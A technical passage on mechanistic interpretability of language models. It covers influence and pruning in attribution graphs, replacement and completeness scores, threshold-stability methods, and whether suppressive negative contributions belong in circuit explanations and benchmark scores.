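Most published graphs have several output nodes, one for each likely next token. Ameisen and colleagues average the rows of $B$ for these logit nodes, weighting each row by its token's probability. If $w$ is a vector with these probabilities at the logit nodes and zeros elsewhere, the influences are the entries of $w^{\top}B$.

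The pseudocode published alongside this definition instead computes $Bw$, which measures how much the logits influence each node. No edges lead out of a logit, so the result is zero for every node, and the next step divides zero by zero. In the example, $Bw$ picks out the column of y, which is all zeros. Reimplementations should follow the prose definition.

Averaging over logits also changes what influence measures. By default, the open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer already cover 95% of the probability. With the three-token vocabulary used earlier to compare targets, this would include Mary and John, at 73% and 27% after rescaling. f, g and the direct edge from x2 each contribute +1 to John's logit, so each has a third of it. Averaging therefore changes f's influence from 62.5% to 54.7%, and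 g's from 25% to 27.2%. These numbers describe what the model used to score both names, but they do not show why it preferred Mary. To examine that preference, the library can also start from the difference between two logits.

### A random walk backward from the output

Influence can also be read as a probability in a random walk. The walk starts at y and repeatedly steps back to one of the current node's inputs, with probability equal to that input's unsigned share, until it reaches an input to the graph. From y, it goes to f with probability 62.5%, to g with 25% and to x2 with 12.5%. From f, it goes to x1 with probability 60% and to x2 with 40%.

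The chance that the walk takes a particular path is the product of the shares along it. Adding up these chances for every path between y and a node gives the chance that the walk visits that node, which is the node's influence. The graph has no loops, so a walk visits each node at most once and the sum doesn't count any walk twice.

The influences of x1 and x2 sum to 100% because every walk ends at one of them. The influences of all four nodes sum to 187.5% because most walks visit two nodes. This sum is the average number of steps in a walk. One walk in eight goes straight to x2 and the rest take two steps, so the average is 0.125 × 1 + 0.875 × 2 = 1.875. It is therefore wrong to say that f has 62.5% of the influence. f is on 62.5% of walks and has a third of the summed influence.

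Influence avoids one defect of maximum flow, which changed when f was on a finer scale. Each share is a ratio of amounts in the same units, so rescaling a feature does not change any step of the walk.

The sum of the influences depends on how many nodes the graph uses to represent one computation. Suppose f were a chain of three features, each only passing its value to the next. Every walk through f would visit all three, so each would have an influence of 0.625 and the sum would rise from 1.875 to 3.125. The influence of g would still be 0.25, but its fraction of the sum would fall from 13.3% to 8%. This matters for pruning, which uses these fractions.

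### Pruning nodes and edges

Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph in two steps. They rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones until these account for about 80% of the summed influence. They then score the remaining edges and keep those that account for about 98% of the summed edge score. The score of an edge from $s$ to $t$ is

$$E_{s\to t} = A_{ts}\, I_t$$

where $I_t$ is the influence of $t$, or its probability weight if $t$ is a logit. In terms of the walk, this is the chance of using that edge. Each step uses one edge, so the edge scores also sum to the average number of steps.

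In the example, the ranking is f, x2, x1, g, and the cumulative percentages are 33.3%, 63.3%, 86.7% and 100%. The smallest set that reaches 80% contains f, x2 and x1, so g is dropped. *DifFRACT* and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) both state the rule this way, the latter with a threshold of 95%. The pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues instead keeps nodes only while the cumulative percentage is at most 80%, so it would stop at 63.3% and drop x1 as well. The two rules differ by one node, which hardly matters in a graph with hundreds of nodes.

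Before scoring the edges, the algorithm normalises the smaller graph again. With g gone, f's share of y rises from 62.5% to 5/6, or 83.3%, and the influences of x1 and x2 both become 50%. The four remaining edges have scores of 0.833 for f→y, 0.5 for x1→f, 0.333 for x2→f and 0.167 for x2→y. The three largest scores make up only 91% of the total, so all four edges stay.

A reader who takes a percentage from a pruned graph therefore needs to know whether it was calculated over all of a node's inputs or only those left after pruning. In this case, the same contribution of +5 is 62.5% when calculated over all inputs and 83.3% when calculated over the remaining ones.

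### What the 80% refers to

Ameisen and colleagues write that their default settings shrink the graph tenfold "while only reducing the behavior explained by 20%". The threshold applies to summed influence, so the remaining graph doesn't necessarily account for 80% of the output. In the example, dropping g leaves 86.7% of the summed influence, but the contributions that still reach y add up to 5 + 1 = 6, which is 150% of y's value. Under the stricter rule that also drops x1, the complete paths that remain are x2→f→y and x2→y, which contribute −10 and +1. This graph keeps 63.3% of the summed influence but would give y a value of −9 instead of 4.

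The threshold does not determine how many walks stay intact either. Removing g, which holds 13.3% of the summed influence, breaks a quarter of the walks. In general, the fraction of broken walks can be as large as the discarded fraction of the summed influence times the average number of steps, here 0.133 × 1.875 = 0.25. If walks averaged five steps, discarding 20% of the summed influence could break all of them. This would happen if the discarded nodes were the inputs at the far end of every walk, each with a small influence.

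Chains of similar features can also change which nodes a threshold keeps. With a threshold of 90%, the example graph would keep g, because the other three nodes together reach only 86.7%. If the chain of three features replaced f, the other nodes would reach 92% and g would be removed, although its contribution had not changed.

The same thresholds can also produce very different amounts of pruning. In the language-model graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, thresholds of 80% and 98% typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. *DifFRACT* used the same thresholds on an image generator and cut nodes by a factor of 2.4 and edges by a factor of 10. It merged each feature across positions before pruning, exempted error nodes from pruning, and ranked text and image nodes separately.

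Software settings vary too. The command-line defaults on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page are 80% and 98%, while the example in the paper by Hanna and colleagues uses 80% and 95%. To reproduce a circuit, a reader needs these settings as well as the name of the pruning method.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Influence can also be used to measure how much of a graph runs through interpretable features instead of error nodes. A backward walk ends when it reaches an error node, and the graph does not show where that node's activity came from.

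Ameisen and colleagues summarise this with two scores, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) restates. The replacement score is the fraction of end-to-end paths, weighted by strength, that run from the token embeddings to the logits entirely through features. This equals the summed influence of the embeddings, or the chance that a walk ends at an embedding instead of an error node:

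$$R = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{embeddings}} I_e$$

The completeness score looks at each node's incoming edges and asks what fraction comes from features or embeddings. It then averages these fractions, weighting each node by its influence on the output. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of $t$'s inputs that comes from error nodes, then

$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1-\varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

where the sums include every node that has inputs, and the output itself has weight 1.

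The example graph has no error nodes, so its replacement and completeness scores are both 1. If the direct contribution of +1 to y came from an error node instead, one walk in eight would end there, and the replacement score would be 0.875. The completeness score is a weighted average of the fraction of each node's input that is explained. In this case, y would have weight 1 and 87.5% of its input explained, while f and g would have weights of 0.625 and 0.25 and all of their input explained, so the score would be (0.875 + 0.625 + 0.25)/1.875 = 0.933.

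Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit. A walk that takes four steps through features and then hits an error node counts as a complete failure for the replacement score, but four of its five steps count towards completeness. The two scores are linked by the average number of steps $L$, counting walks that end at errors:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1-R}{L}$$

The numerator is the chance that a walk ends at an error. Dividing it by $L$ gives the fraction of all steps that land on an error. In the example, 1 − 0.125/1.875 is again 0.933.

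Neither score uses the signs of the contributions or tests whether the features' labels are accurate. A better score also doesn't always come with a lower reconstruction error in the transcoder or autoencoder. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* tested both scores on 300 conversations, using sparse autoencoders, which learn features by reconstructing a model's activations. Features trained to describe a whole turn of conversation scored better than features trained on single tokens and then combined across the turn, but their autoencoder was slightly worse at reconstructing activations token by token, with a normalised error of 0.167 against 0.162.

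Researchers also use these names for scores on graphs that a person has simplified. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* defines both scores in its glossary, for Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, by the influence that passes through features the user has grouped. Features outside the groups therefore lower the score even if they are interpretable. A replacement score of 0.6 could mean that the transcoders missed 40% of the computation or that the user left 40% of it ungrouped.

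### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues used these scores to compare cross-layer transcoders with ordinary ones trained separately for each layer, and illustrated the difference with two pairs of graphs. Each set of transcoders had 10 million features in total.

| Measure | Example prompt | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | completed with "telephone" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
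| Completeness score | completed with "telephone" | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | analogy between capital cities | 2.3 | 3.7 |

*One Nonlinearity Left* presents the path lengths and replacement scores as general results, but each pair of values comes from a single prompt. The cross-layer transcoders also did better on average over 260 prompts, and changing the type of transcoder helped more than adding features.

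The two graphs differ much more in replacement than in completeness, mainly because their walks differ in length. In both graphs, about one step in five lands on an error node. By the formula linking the scores, walks average 0.39/0.20, or about 2 steps, in the cross-layer graph and 0.63/0.22, or about 2.9, in the per-layer graph. The longer per-layer walks therefore have more chances to reach an error node. The features in each layer might explain their immediate neighbours almost equally well.

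(The published path lengths are averages of something slightly different. They count only walks that reach an embedding, so error nodes do not cut them short.)

Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths by merging chains of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph replaced this path with features in layer 1. Merging the features makes the graph easier to read and removes the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain.

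But a shorter path is not necessarily more accurate. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph omits this exchange. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents its mechanism. A better replacement score would then come partly from leaving out steps that the model takes.

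### What pruning costs

The scores can also measure the loss from pruning if the analyst treats discarded nodes as error nodes. In the original example graph, pruning g this way gives a replacement score of 0.75, because a quarter of the walks now end at g. The average number of steps falls to 1.625 because walks that reach g stop there, so completeness is 1 − 0.25/1.625 = 0.846. Treating g as an error also leaves f's share of y at 62.5%, so percentages in the pruned graph still refer to the original total.

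For one prompt, in which the model completes an invented acronym, Ameisen and colleagues report how the node threshold affects the graph.

| Node threshold | Completeness score | Nodes kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.8 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 27 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 removes more than three quarters of the nodes and reduces completeness by 17 points. A further reduction to 0.7 halves the remaining graph and takes off another 12 points. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary, a manual compromise between keeping the important paths and keeping the graph readable. Nothing in the table shows that 0.8 is the correct value, and a circuit with 27 nodes could support a different interpretation from one with 236.

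Long prompts cause a similar problem even before pruning. To save computation, the analyst can build the graph gradually, tracing back only from the nodes that currently seem most influential. Untraced nodes count as errors, so a low score might reflect stopping early rather than poor features.

### Varying the thresholds on purpose

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, set out to measure how much a circuit depends on these choices. The method computes one attribution graph, prunes it with several combinations of node and edge thresholds, and records how often each edge survives. With $K$ combinations, the stability of an edge $e$ is

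$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of pruned graphs that contain } e}{K}$$

Edges with a stability of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh calls edges that survive in at least half of the graphs contingent and suggests reporting them as alternatives. The remaining edges count as noise. The extra work takes about a fifth of a second per graph.

If each threshold setting keeps everything that a stricter one keeps, the consensus is just the strictest circuit. Parekh found this on all 70 test prompts with three such settings. The solution was to vary the node and edge thresholds in opposite directions, for example by pairing a strict node threshold (60%) with a loose edge threshold (99%), and a loose node threshold (90%) with a strict edge threshold (95%). With nine settings chosen this way, the consensus matched one of the individual circuits on only 8 of 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and on none of 20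 for Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts were short factual completions, such as capitals, arithmetic and trivia.

The clearest result is that two circuits from the same graph shared, on average, only about a third of their combined edges (33% for Gemma and 35% for Llama). Each pair had the same model, prompt, transcoders and edge weights, so the thresholds alone accounted for the difference. This is good evidence against presenting a single pruned circuit as the definitive one.

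Parekh also reports that the consensus is about 40 times smaller than the union, which contains every edge that survived at least once. An appendix gives 625 consensus edges, or 2.5% of the union, for three settings where each circuit contains the stricter ones. In that case, the factor of 40 compares the strictest circuit with the loosest and doesn't measure agreement between settings that differ in more than strictness.

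### Influence retained

To judge whether such a small circuit still explains the output, Parekh uses a measure called influence retained. Despite the name, it does not use the influence matrix. It adds up the absolute contributions $|r_e|$ on the edges of the circuit $S$ and divides by the same sum over the whole graph:

$$IR(S) = \frac{\sum_{e \in S} |r_e|}{\sum_{e} |r_e|}$$

With nine settings, the consensus retained 81% on Gemma and 89% on Llama. These figures are less reassuring than they look because the sum mixes units. In the example graph, the absolute contributions total 22, and the four edges left after dropping g total 16, so the circuit retains 72.7%. If f were measured on a scale twice as fine, the edges into f would double to +12 and −8 while every other contribution stayed the same. The circuit would then retain 26/32, or 81.3%, even though the network computed the same function.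 The sum also counts each edge by its size alone, even if the node it feeds has almost no effect on the output.

Parekh compared the consensus with sets of the same number of edges drawn from the union. The consensus had a higher retention score than the edges with the highest influence on 47 of 50 Gemma prompts and 19 of 20 Llama prompts. But the edges with the largest absolute contributions would by definition have the highest possible score, so the competing edges must have been ranked by some other quantity. The result is therefore stronger evidence that two measures of influence disagree than that the consensus is better.

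The results for randomly chosen edges are harder to understand. The consensus beat them on all 20 Llama prompts but on only 37 of 50 Gemma prompts. Since two circuits share about a third of their edges, the consensus can be at most about a third of the union, and an equal number of random edges should retain a third of the total or less. It is unclear how random edges could match a circuit that retains 81% on the other 13 Gemma prompts.

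Another test compared how each circuit and the full graph divided influence among the output logits. The average KL divergence was 0.001 for the consensus and 0.40 for the influence-ranked edges. A few extreme prompts produced most of this gap. The test also compares graphs only with each other, not with the model's behaviour.

### Patching the consensus circuit

The patching experiment does involve the model. For 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the consensus nodes' activations with their values on another prompt with a different answer, then measured how far the logits moved towards that answer.

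| Patched nodes | Average shift | Percentage of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Every node in the union | 34.2 | 100% |
| Consensus nodes | 19.4 | 57% |
| Random nodes, same number | 6.8 | 20% |
| Nodes with similar influence, same number | 1.6 | 5% |

The consensus nodes affect the answer far more than chance would predict, but they produce only 57% of the shift that the union does, so much of the effect depends on nodes outside the consensus. The 57% is relative to the union, not to the whole model. Nodes with similar influence did worse than random ones, which is surprising because a good measure of importance should have put them ahead. In a related analysis with three settings, an edge's stability had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of ablating it, so robustness to the choice of threshold is weak evidence that an edge has a large effect.

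The example graph shows how an edge can be essential and still be left out of the consensus. With the edge threshold fixed at 98%, a node threshold of 60% keeps f and x2, 80% adds x1, and 90% adds g. The edges f→y, x2→y and x2→f survive at all three node thresholds, so they form the consensus. The edge x1→f survives at only two and would count as contingent. But x1→f is the only positive input to f, and without it f would be inactive and contribute nothing to y.

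More threshold combinations would not solve this problem, because every setting uses the same unsigned shares, which rank x2 above x1. Parekh states that stability measures robustness only within the chosen family of settings. To test the normalisation itself, an analyst would have to vary it too, for example by also pruning with positive parts, which rank x1 above x2.

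## Whether negative contributions belong in the explanation

Parekh varied the pruning thresholds but kept one rule for turning contributions into shares, and that rule determines how negative contributions are treated. A net total lets them cancel positive ones, an absolute total adds their magnitudes to the positive ones, and a positive total leaves them out. Oskin treats the choice as a question of fact and thinks only the net total describes the prediction, because most of the push against a predicted token is a by-product of how a transformer manages its residual stream. But other researchers have found attention heads that reliably suppress particular answers, and a net total can hide them.

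### Fifty-three components or twenty-four thousand

Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and examined 115 predictions where its most likely next token had a probability of at least 30%. Each of the model's 46,080 components is either an MLP neuron or one of the 64 channels of an attention head. Oskin calculated each component's contribution to the centred logit, ranked the components, and counted how many it takes to reach 90% of the total.

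| Total | Median number of components |
|---|---|
| Net | 53 |
| Positive | 11,974 |
| Absolute | 23,971 |

Every row uses the same predictions and contributions, but the largest count is 452 times the smallest because positive and negative contributions cancel. On this model, the contributions against the predicted token add up to a median of 20 times the net total, a cancellation ratio of 41. Across eighteen models, twelve of them trained by other developers, the median is seven times the net total, a cancellation ratio of 15. Among those twelve, the net count ranges from 31 to 330 components and the absolute count from 3,291 to 210,394.

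The example graph shows the same pattern on a small scale. The direct contributions to y are +5 (from f), −2 and +1 (from x2). f alone exceeds 90% of the net total of 4, f and x2 together exceed 90% of the positive total of 6, and all three contributions are needed to exceed 90% of the absolute total of 8.

The 53 components supply 90% of the net total, which is much less than 90% of what raised the logit. If the opposing contributions are 20 times the net total, the positive ones are 21 times it. The 53 components then account for 0.9/21, or about 4%, of the positive contributions. The other 96% cancel almost exactly against the negative ones. Arithmetic can't show which positive contributions "survive" this cancellation, and giving the credit to the largest ones is a choice that needs support from experiments. (Oskin also removed these components, and kept small sets of components while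 removing the rest.)

Oskin reports that the count barely depends on the 90% threshold, since raising it to 99% increases the count by only 16 to 25%. But even at 99%, the count leaves out about 95% of the positive total. The ranking puts all the positive contributions first, so the running total would climb to 21 times the net total before the negative contributions brought it back down.

The count also depends on how one defines a component. When Oskin treated each attention head as a single unit, the median count fell from 53 to 24, and attention's share of the components rose from 27% to 45%.

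A net total can also fail on a particular model. In one copy of the main model, trained from a different random start, four attention channels wrote large constants at every position and dominated the sum. The net count fell to one or two components, and the net total was negative on 39% of the test cases. Subtracting the constants raised the count to 94 and reduced the share of cases with a negative total to 3%.

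### The evidence for upkeep

Oskin attributes the opposing mass to the work a transformer must do to carry information from layer to layer and keep many concepts apart in one vector space. To measure this work, Oskin fitted a fixed linear map from the stream entering a layer to the stream leaving it, then tested the map on new positions. In the median layer, the map accounted for 74% of what the layer added. When Oskin replaced a single layer's output with the map's prediction, the model still produced the same token in a median of 92% of cases. Much of a layer's work is therefore the same transformation regardless of the next word.

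The 74% is a ratio of lengths. As a share of squared length, the usual measure of explained variance, it is about 55%. The 74% also describes the layer's whole update, not just the part that raises or lowers one token's logit. A good linear fit doesn't prove that the layer is only doing housekeeping. If a layer always subtracted a fraction of whatever token the residual stream currently favoured, a fixed linear map would fit it well, but the layer would be making the model less confident.

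In a second measurement, which bears more directly on logits, Oskin split each component's activation into its average over positions and the deviation from that average. On the main model, the averages produced about three quarters of both the positive and the negative mass, which fits the idea of upkeep well. They produced half on GPT-2 small and only a quarter on Gemma-3 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. In those two larger models, most of the negative mass changes with the context, so "constant overhead" does not describe it.

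Oskin also considered whether the rest of the model might be computing rival answers. The runner-up token does receive a large net contribution, between 63% and 84% of the top token's. But each rival answer is supported by only dozens of components in the smaller models and up to about two hundred in the larger ones, far too few to account for the tens of thousands whose contributions cancel.

### The specificity test

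If the opposing contributions are not part of the prediction, a ranking that ignores them should pick out components that affect the predicted token and little else. Oskin tested this by removing the top $k$ components and dividing the fall in the predicted token's logit by the average absolute change in all other logits. Oskin calls this ratio specificity, and a high value means that the removal affected the predicted token much more than it affected other tokens on average.

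| Components ranked by | 4 removed | 16 removed | 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Size of activation | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Signed ranking scored higher than absolute ranking at every size. This is a good reason not to rank by absolute value when looking for the components that promote a token, but it is weaker evidence on whether suppressors belong in an explanation, because removing a suppressor raises the target's logit, which by definition reduces the score. In the example graph, removing g raises y from 4 to 6, so an absolute ranking would score lower for including g even if g were the best-understood part of the network.

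The test also cannot be used to choose between the net total and the positive total. Both rank the components in the same order, from the most positive contribution down, and differ only in how many components are counted. For any fixed $k$, the test therefore removes the same components and gives the same score.

### The search for circuits that rule out a token

Oskin looked separately for suppressors, components that act specifically against a token that loses. Such components should exist if a model reaches its answer by pushing down the alternatives. To find cases with two candidate tokens, Oskin collected a hundred pairs of positions from ordinary text for each of six models. The two positions in a pair share their last four tokens, but the model confidently predicts X at the first and Y at the second, so the difference must come from earlier in the text.

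At the second position, where X loses, X still had a positive net push on at least 95% of the pairs. Its sixteen strongest promoters gave it between 48% and 73% of the push they gave it where it won. X lost because Y's promoters pushed harder, by a median of three to five logits.

Comparing negative contributions requires controls, because the most negative of tens of thousands of numbers will look impressive even if they mean nothing. Oskin used three controls: a competitor drawn at random from the model's fifty most likely tokens, a random token from the whole vocabulary, and X's contributions with only their signs shuffled. The table gives the results for the four models with ordinary activation functions. "Lift" is the rise in a token's logit after removing the eight components that lower it most.

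| Model | Negative mass ÷ positive mass: X | Competitor | Random token | Lift: X | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The components pushed the losing token down no more than they pushed down a token that was never close to winning. The negative mass was also no more concentrated than expected by chance. On the main model, 26% of the components accounted for 90% of it, the same share as with shuffled signs. On GPT-2 small, the share was 24%, against 23% with shuffled signs. Oskin then looked for components that pushed X down at the second position but not at the first, and the strongest were about as strong as the strongest for the control tokens. Subtracting each component's constant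 part did not change the conclusions.

This is solid evidence that most of the opposing mass is not a hidden circuit for choosing between two candidates. Whether it rules out smaller, more specialised suppressors depends on what they look like.

### Heads that lower the right answer

The best-known suppressors are two heads in the IOI circuit that lower the correct name's logit, heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small (the first number is the layer). Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers because they act like name movers with the sign reversed. To test this, they calculated what each head would write if it attended only to one name, reversed the sign, and checked whether that name's logit was among the five highest. It was for 98% of names, compared with 12% for an average head.

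Wang and colleagues could only guess what the heads were for. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text. They found that when earlier components predict a token that has already appeared, the head attends back to the earlier appearance and lowers that token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

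The weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues worked out what the head would do in an idealised setting where its input contains only one token. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten the head suppressed most. For 96%, a residual stream that predicted a token made the head attend to that token more than to any other. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 77% of its effect on the model's output remained. The head reduces the model's loss overall. It looks harmful on IOI only because the correct answer there is a name that has already appeared.

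If this head's contribution cancels against those of the name movers in a sum, the total will hide one of the most thoroughly explained components in any language model. McDougall and colleagues warn that attribution methods that search only for positive components can miss such heads and so give unfaithful explanations.

Whether a suppressor counts as negative depends on the target. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2 Medium that resembles the negative name movers but lowers the logit of the repeated name instead of the correct one. If the target is the logit of Mary minus that of John, lowering John's logit is a positive contribution, and a net count includes it. If the target is Mary's centred logit, as in Oskin's method, lowering John's logit hardly changes the target.

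Features can also suppress one another inside the network. In the example graph, f receives +6 from x1 and −4 from x2. Because x1 alone far exceeds 90% of the net total of 2, a net count of f's inputs includes x1 and leaves out x2. Yet without the −4, f would be 6 instead of 2 and y would be 14 instead of 4. Cancellation at this level is even heavier in real models. In Oskin's main model, about a dozen sources reach 90% of the net input to a component, but reaching 90% of the absolute input takes many thousands.

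Suppression can contribute to a behaviour without being its main cause. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared two accounts of how a model handles negated prompts, constructing the negative answer and suppression. It found evidence for both, but construction played the larger part, and attention in the middle layers suppressed only weakly.

### Whether the search could have found them

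Oskin's search covered six models, including GPT-2 small, which is known to contain copy suppression heads. The search found nothing unusual in that model, but several features of its design would have made these heads hard to detect.

The search examined how components push against the losing token. On IOI prompts, the negative name movers push against the winning token. Removing them makes the model more confident in the answer it already gives, so they would not count as components that suppress another token.

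Oskin's check for components that switch on has a related problem. Copy suppression gets stronger as the model predicts a repeated token more strongly. If X appears earlier in both texts, the copy-suppression head should push X down at the first position, where the model strongly predicts X, and perhaps less at the second. The check would then exclude the head, because it covered only components that did not push X down at the first position.

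The size of the units also matters, because Oskin counted each channel as a separate component. A head has 64 channels, or 0.14% of the model's components, so removing the eight most negative components could remove at most an eighth of a head's channels. A head could have a large effect without any one channel standing out if its channels each contribute modestly in the same direction.

Copy suppression is also concentrated in a small part of the text. The 5% of predictions that head 10.7 affects most account for half of its benefit to the model. McDougall and colleagues sampled from these predictions and found that 80% of the sample were cases of copy suppression. Oskin reports medians over a hundred pairs, which would hardly change if a head mattered a lot in five of them.

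Finally, a competitor from the top fifty may also be a repeated word that the head suppresses. On GPT-2 small, removing the eight strongest opponents raised the losing token by 1.6 logits and the competitor by 1.8. Oskin takes the similarity as a sign that the opposition does not depend on the particular token, but a mechanism that lowers every overconfident repetition would also affect both.

The search could still have caught some instances of copy suppression. When head 10.7 lowers the score of a wrong word that would otherwise have won, that word is the kind of losing token Oskin examined, so the results should have shown copy suppression if it decided many of the hundred pairs. A more direct check would run the same search on IOI prompts, adding each head's channels together and examining the winning token as well as the losing one. If that search failed to pick out heads 10.7 and 11.10,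 its failure to find suppressors elsewhere would be weak evidence that there are none.

So far, the two sides have mostly described different things. Oskin has shown that absolute totals include tens of thousands of components whose opposition is unrelated to the particular token, while McDougall and colleagues have shown that one head's opposition is quite specific. A net count is therefore a reasonable way to list what promotes an answer, but it should not serve as evidence that nothing opposed it.

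### Two benchmark scores

Those who build benchmarks for circuit analysis have also had to decide whether to count negative contributions. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, found that researchers were using "faithfulness" for two aims. Some wanted circuits that help the model do well on a task, while others wanted every component with a measurable effect, whether it helped or hurt. Some studies searched for circuits with one aim and scored them by the other.

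The benchmark keeps both aims and scores them separately. For a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ within a whole model $\mathcal{N}$, everything outside the circuit takes the value it would have on a contrasting prompt. If $m$ is the resulting logit difference and $\emptyset$ is the circuit with nothing in it, faithfulness is

$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\emptyset)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\emptyset)}$$

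This is a signed share of the model's total effect, so it can exceed 100%. Let $\mathcal{C}_k$ be the circuit a method finds when it may keep a fraction $k$ of the edges. The two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk$$

Including edges that help performance raises CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is lower for circuits that behave more like the whole model, and 0 is best. The benchmark tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. The smallest circuits have little effect on either score, because sizes up to a tenth of the edges cover only a tenth of the range. A method whose circuits recovered no performance until every edge was included would get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of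 0.75.

The three edges into y show how the scores diverge. Suppose the empty circuit gives 0 and each edge adds its contribution. A simple average over the three circuit sizes then gives the following.

| Order in which edges join | One edge | Two edges | Three edges | Average $f$ | Average distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: f, x2, g | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Absolute: f, g, x2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 |

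The signed order is better on the first measure because it adds g as late as possible, while the absolute order is better on the second because it adds g early.

The benchmark's software does the same thing. It ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD, so one method produces two families of circuits. The published results show this even without the code. For a single family of circuits, CMD can never be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, because the average size of a set of deviations is at least the size of their average:

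$$\text{CMD} \ge |1 - \text{CPR}|$$

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition on this benchmark. For GPT-2 small on IOI, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients had a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. A single family of circuits with that CPR would have a CMD of at least 0.85, so the same edge scores must have produced two different sets of circuits, one that behaves almost exactly like the model and another that exaggerates the model's preference by 85% on average. On Gemma-2, the CPR for IOI was 3.20. A circuit like that may be good at identifying the edges that contribute positively, but it reproduces the model's behaviour poorly.

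A circuit can also have a low CMD without including the suppressors. Wang and colleagues compared their full IOI circuit with a simpler one that left out the negative name movers and the backup heads. The simpler circuit's logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, while the full circuit's was 0.46 away. But when they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model, the full circuit tracked the model more closely, and the model often did much better than the simpler circuit. Backup heads may explain much of this, since they take over when other heads are removed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of including the negative heads. When Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging removals, both circuits failed about equally badly.

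Ranking by absolute score goes back at least to Syed and colleagues, who judged their method by how well it recovered circuits that people had already mapped. One of these, the IOI circuit, includes the negative name movers, so a ranking without negative edges would have been at a disadvantage in recovering it.

### Edges with unstable signs

All of this assumes that an edge has a definite sign. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues' competition entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored the edges on ten resampled versions of the training data. Scores were positive on some samples and negative on others for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

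One remedy removes edges whose sign is uncertain, using a confidence interval around each edge's average score. Another reserves places for the most positive edges and fills the rest with the edges whose scores are largest in absolute value. The table gives each remedy's CMD on validation data; a lower CMD is better.

| Model and task | Absolute ranking | Places reserved for positive edges | Unstable edges removed |
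|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 0.123 | 0.106 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 0.042 | 0.055 | 0.049 |

Reserving places for positive edges helped in three settings and hurt in the other three, even though Nikankin and colleagues chose the proportion separately for each setting. On the public test data, they combined it with a more thorough search for the best set of edges. The combination beat plain absolute ranking in four of six settings, by at most 0.003, and lost in the other two, by up to 0.010. Absolute ranking may well pick too many negative edges in some models, but these results do not support a general rule for how many negative edges to keep.

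Removing unstable edges, whose sign is uncertain, improved CPR in all six settings on the validation data but worsened CMD in four of them. Circuits performed better without these edges but often behaved less like the full model. The edges may have real effects that vary from prompt to prompt, or the filter may have left too few edges to fill the larger circuits.

The filter is also looser than a true 95% confidence filter. Nikankin and colleagues divide the spread of an edge's score across resamples by the square root of the number of resamples. That spread already estimates the uncertainty of the score, so with ten resamples the interval is about three times too narrow.

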